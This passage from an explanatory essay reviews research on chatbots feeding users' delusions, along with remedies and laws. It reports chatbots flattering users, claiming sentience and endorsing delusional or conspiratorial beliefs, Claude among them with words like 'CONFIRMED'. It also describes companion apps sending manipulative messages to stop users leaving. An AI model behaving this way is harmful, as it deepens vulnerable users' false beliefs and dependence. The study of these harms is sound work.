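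Reviews of these reports mostly propose explanations for others to test. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a model's sycophancy and false statements. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, warn that chatbots may validate ideas of persecution or grandeur. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose a feedback loop between user and chatbot. However, they base their review largely on media accounts and court documents, and they call AI-induced psychosis a working construct rather than a validated clinical entity. The reviews largely agree, but their agreement adds little evidence if they rely on the same few reports.

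### What the chat logs contain

Complete chat logs at least record what both sides wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some had answered a survey seeking people whom chatbots had harmed psychologically, and others came through the Human Line Project. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

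The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, and had a Gemini model apply them. The model scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three preceding messages as context. The researchers then checked 560 of these judgements by hand. The model's judgements matched those of the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time, though its accuracy varied widely between codes.

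Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Nine of the 19 logs involved invented scientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one log. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages.

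Moore and colleagues also labelled over 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages sycophantic, but this figure may be misleading because one of the codes behind it covers summarising what the user has just said, which appeared in 36 per cent of messages. ELIZA did something similar, and so do good therapists. Without logs from ordinary users, we can't tell how unusual these conversations were.

Conversations tended to be longer when the chatbots claimed to be sentient. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write and receive them.

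### Who leads whom?

Television and radio have long appeared in people's delusions without necessarily causing them, and in 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. A chatbot might likewise supply the subject of a delusion without changing the course of the illness. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on logs from 19 users, again drawn mainly from the Human Line Project.

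Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message pushes the log-odds up (the logarithm of the odds), and the push fades with every turn:

push after t turns = β × e^(−λt).

Here β is the initial strength of the influence and λ is how fast it fades. The researchers estimated both separately for each of four routes of influence. The average in the last column depends on how the delusional messages were spaced, because the effects of messages close together add up.

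| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average push during the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest average effect on what it wrote later. That effect, 1.09, roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. The chatbot's average effect on the user, 0.38, raises the odds of a delusional message from the user by a little under half. If the man with the number 417 were having a conversation like these, the chatbot's first four agreements would be a large part of why it agreed a fifth time.

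A version of the model with no influence from chatbot to user predicted the messages significantly worse. This counts against the idea that the chatbots only echoed their users, but it doesn't prove that they made anyone more deluded. As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, something that the logs don't record could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages. For example, a user who stops sleeping may send stranger messages, get stranger replies and become more deluded, whatever the replies contain.

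The labels are another weakness. A separate language model labelled the messages, and human raters disagreed with about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. Its input also included the three preceding messages, often with the chatbot's last reply among them. If a user wrote "Yes, exactly" after a delusional reply, the model might mark the user's message as delusional because of that reply. This could create some of the apparent influence even if the user's beliefs hadn't changed.

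Agreeing with a delusion might also do no more harm than flatly contradicting it, which often doesn't work. The study did not examine what happened after chatbots refused to agree or corrected the user.

### How many users are affected?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number of people at about 560,000 a week, based on 800 million weekly users.

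OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, or even how many have a diagnosis. OpenAI's definitions distinguish psychosis and mania from milder signs such as isolated delusions, so the figure may leave out someone who is otherwise well but believes that a number is sending him messages. It may also include many people who aren't ill, because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

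With something this rare, a few false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose that 0.02 per cent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else. It would flag

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.05% = 0.068%

of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and only about a quarter of them would be real cases. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.

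Some users would have psychosis even if chatbots didn't exist. If one person in 300 has a psychotic disorder and ChatGPT's users are typical, its 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with one. To estimate the effect of chatbots, researchers would need to compare the rate of new cases among users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. We can't compare this with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while this study counted conversations that carried a risk of false belief.

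In some of these conversations, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse elaborate stories of persecution or a user's claim to a grand spiritual identity. Some users appeared to adopt and act on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

### Attachment, addiction and longer studies

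OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly, for a bond in which a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore and suffers when they are apart. Attachment differs from behavioural addiction, which involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life or continuing despite real harm.

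Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues applied these definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. Many people who are fond of a chatbot, or who use it every day for reassurance, meet neither definition.

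The review doesn't rule out attachment or addiction. It was not exhaustive, and some of its original search records had been lost. Other researchers use the terms more freely. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists "epistemic rabbit holes" as one of the three types. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites research in which people who anthropomorphized a chatbot more were also more attached to it, and more attached people scored higher for addiction. But *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. A high score therefore means only that someone agreed with a researcher's list of statements. A false belief can also grow without attachment or addiction if someone, like the man with the number 417, keeps asking and trusts the answers.

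Long-term experiments are rare. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised study that followed chatbot users for several weeks. People who used the chatbot heavily or in emotionally expressive ways were sometimes lonelier and more reliant on it, while others seemed to get short-term relief or company. The study did not examine delusions.

Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, but they can test weaker versions of the same process, as Cheng and colleagues did with quarrels. Nobody has shown that the shifts in judgement they found add up over weeks, or turn into delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. A study could follow a large group of people from before they began using chatbots heavily, recording their sleep, drug use, symptoms and conversations. It wouldn't be an experiment, but it could show whether the unusual beliefs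 usually came before the long nights of chatting or after them.

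## What reduces these effects

Researchers know little about how to stop a false belief from growing over months of conversation, but they have tested many ways to make people more careful with a single answer. A good remedy makes people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. Most remedies take extra time, are less convenient or reduce trust.

### Removing human-like wording

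Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot answers to seem less human. They listed 28 types of change, drawn from these edits and from proposals in earlier papers, such as deleting "I think", apologies and questions about the user's feelings. Participants sometimes disagreed on what sounded human. Some removed "maybe" because doubt suggests a mind, while others added hedges so that the program wouldn't seem to hold an opinion. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager between 2008 and 2012 to say it was "a young AI" in those years, which still implies that the program had a youth. The researchers did not test whether the edits worked, and only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed such changes had tested theirs.

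Developers can also train a model to sound less human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, first needed a way to measure human-like tone. They used an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is to follow "it said":

score = log [P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text)].

"Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs of answers where people had preferred the less human-like answer.

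The trained model sounded less human and did better than the original on tests of reasoning and safety, but worse on a test of ordinary chat. A control model trained on preferred answers regardless of tone had a similar overall score, so the improvement probably didn't come from the change of tone. When people compared answers, they preferred the trained model's 40 per cent of the time and the original's 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the trained model's answers more to the point, while others missed the friendliness.

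A less human tone therefore seems to reduce quality only slightly, but the experiment did not measure whether people would rely on the model less. Earlier results suggest that the effect on reliance would be modest at most. Kadambi and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth affected trust much less than its competence did. In the experiments on quarrels, a friendly style did not make people feel more in the right than a neutral one. A chatbot that stops sounding fond of its users but still takes their side would probably mislead them about as much.

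### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache on three Mondays in a row and asks why. It might reply:

> Oh no, that sounds exhausting! I think you've spotted something important. Sleeping late at the weekend shifts your body clock, so the alarm feels harsher on Monday, stress builds up and the headache follows. I'd trust your instincts on this one.

Removing the human-like wording gives:

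> Sleeping late at the weekend shifts the body clock. The Monday alarm then causes more stress, which causes the headache.

The sympathy and flattery have gone, but she never mentioned sleeping late, and the invented explanation now reads like a textbook. A better answer would change the content too:

> Three Mondays could be a coincidence. A change in sleep or caffeine at the weekend can bring on a headache, but you haven't mentioned either. For six weeks, you could write down each day how you slept, how much coffee you drank and whether you had a headache. A doctor should check the headaches if they are severe or getting worse.

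Coincidence is a serious possibility here. If she gets headaches on two random days each week, the chance that at least one day of the week brings a headache three weeks running is about

7 × (2/7)³ = 0.16,

or 16 per cent. The last answer admits this and tells her how to find out more, but it gives her less comfort and more work.

### Stating uncertainty

An early test of hedged answers, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They could look things up wherever they liked, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two of the groups, half of the engine's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other (such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). The table shows how often people answered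 correctly.

| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 74% | 78% | 65% |

First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Impersonal hedges helped less, and the improvement could be due to chance. But people who read first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, rating their willingness at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who read no hedges.

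The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether that particular answer was wrong. People in the first-person group did about as well on answers without a hedge (74 per cent) as on answers with one (76 per cent). The hedges therefore seem to have made them more careful in general. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers might help more.

The group without AI did best, largely because the AI was wrong half the time and people who saw its answers did much less research. People who saw AI answers without hedges used their own internet searches for only 19 per cent of their answers, compared with 93 per cent in the group without AI. A more accurate system would have been a better substitute for searching.

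This result complicates the advice to remove "I" from chatbot answers. The first-person hedge was the more effective warning, and it did not make the system seem more human than an answer with no hedge did.

Hedges can mislead if they don't match the model's accuracy. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models at the time systematically failed to express their uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues showed that matching the wording to the model's own probabilities can help, but users can't tell whether a developer has done this.

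Even a clear warning may have little effect on what people believe. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage.

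People rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so a randomly assigned indicator affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct. Low-confidence answers, some marked "30%", still scored above the middle of the scale. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

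Part of the problem may be that people interpret "confidence" differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A developer could avoid some of this confusion by writing "about three in ten answers like this one are correct", if it had measured that figure.

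### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let readers check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model, and varied whether each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources did what a good remedy should, increasing reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reducing reliance on wrong ones.

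However, people who saw sources were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This could leave them worse off if the sources were irrelevant or invented, a problem the researchers also encountered with real chatbots. People also may not open the links. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers, but said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant reported assuming the answer was right if a link's title matched the AI's answer.

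In Kim and colleagues' study, people also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. These contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. Even so, developers could use software to find and highlight contradictions. Removing them without correcting the answer would do harm by hiding a useful warning.

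### Deciding first, disclaimers and reminders

Another approach changes when people see the answer rather than the answer itself. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, these designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, though they still followed some. People liked the most effective designs least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

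The simulated AI wasn't a chatbot, so applying the result to language models takes some extrapolation. In experiments by Colombatto et al. and Jones et al., people answered before seeing a model's advice, and many still switched to wrong answers. Neither team tested a group that saw the advice first, so it's unclear whether deciding first helped. Writing down an answer at least lets people notice that they have changed their minds and ask what new fact persuaded them.

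Disclaimers take less effort. Marusich and colleagues describe experiments by Bo and colleagues in which a permanently visible disclaimer tended to improve how appropriately people relied on a language model. Other methods, such as highlighting uncertain passages, could reduce overreliance but slowed decisions. A disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. At best it prompts people to check, and they may stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

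Reminding users that they are talking to a machine addresses a different mistake. Freire and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, proposed by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. A chatbot could explain what it is before a long conversation, step out of character from time to time, or invite users to change its personality settings so that they see it as something people have built. Freire and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone is enough.

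The experiments on quarrels support this doubt, since telling people that advice came from an AI did not weaken its influence on them. Reminders may even harm some users. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that someone who confides in a chatbot because she has nobody else may become more distressed if it keeps telling her that it isn't human. The risk is plausible, but it would take an experiment with isolated users to show how often this happens. It is still a reason to be careful about when a reminder appears, especially if the user has just mentioned suicide.

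### Teaching and arguing the other side

Teaching people how models work has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues' machine video made people warier of explanations that contradicted themselves, but not of consistent explanations for wrong answers. Freire and colleagues describe week-long workshops in which school students programmed Amazon's Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not see it as significantly less human-like. A week of successful projects could easily make students fond of a device, so lessons probably need to explain the technology and discuss misplaced trust directly.

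Psychologists were studying "considering the opposite" long before chatbots. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Asking them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result made their judgements less one-sided, while telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference. The woman with the headaches could ask herself whether she would have believed the same explanation if her headaches had come on Thursdays.

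Trying to think of alternative outcomes can backfire if it is too difficult. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding alternatives as a sign that there were few. Thinking of one or two good alternatives may therefore work better than trying to list ten.

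A user can easily find alternatives to a chatbot's answer by asking it for the best case against that answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar method, in which two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Some of this improvement came from learning what was in the story. The debaters could also quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations, so judges had some facts they could trust.

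Ordinary users rarely have such a check. A model can also argue well against a true answer, so the useful parts of its argument are the facts the user can verify. Asking for the cases for and against an answer in a new conversation is also better than replying "Are you sure?", which led some older models to abandon correct answers.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must give users this information no later than their first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

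Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances.

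The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, so a developer might not avoid the ban by showing that no employee planned the behaviour. But the harm requirement excludes most everyday flattery. For example, a chatbot that tells a man he was right to skip his sister's wedding probably doesn't break this law.

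Companion apps are a more likely target of EU law. Freire and colleagues describe an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that when users wanted to leave, some companion apps sent manipulative messages to keep them talking. One app, Flourish, sent none, so companies can avoid them. Whether such a message breaks EU law would still depend on the harm it caused.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is not one. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. According to Freire and colleagues, New York requires operators of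 AI companions to give all users a notice that the companion isn't human, both at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours during continuing use.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required more than disclosure. It barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or create dependence, and required companion services to let users leave easily. It also proposed a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ.

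| Rule | Applies since | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to disclose | 2 August 2026 | Mistaking a program for a person |
| EU ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Any bias, if a system uses it to distort decisions and cause significant harm |
| California's companion law | 1 January 2026 | Mistaking a program for a person, self-harm, and long sessions by minors |
| China's interaction rules | 15 July 2026 | Mistaking a program for a person, and emotional dependence (in the draft) |

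The disclosure rules address only one part of anthropomorphism, the belief that a human is replying. They do little for someone who knows she is using a program but thinks it cares about her, and they don't address false patterns or persuasive stories. A notice that the chatbot is a machine would be true above any of the three answers about Monday headaches, so it wouldn't help a reader judge between them.
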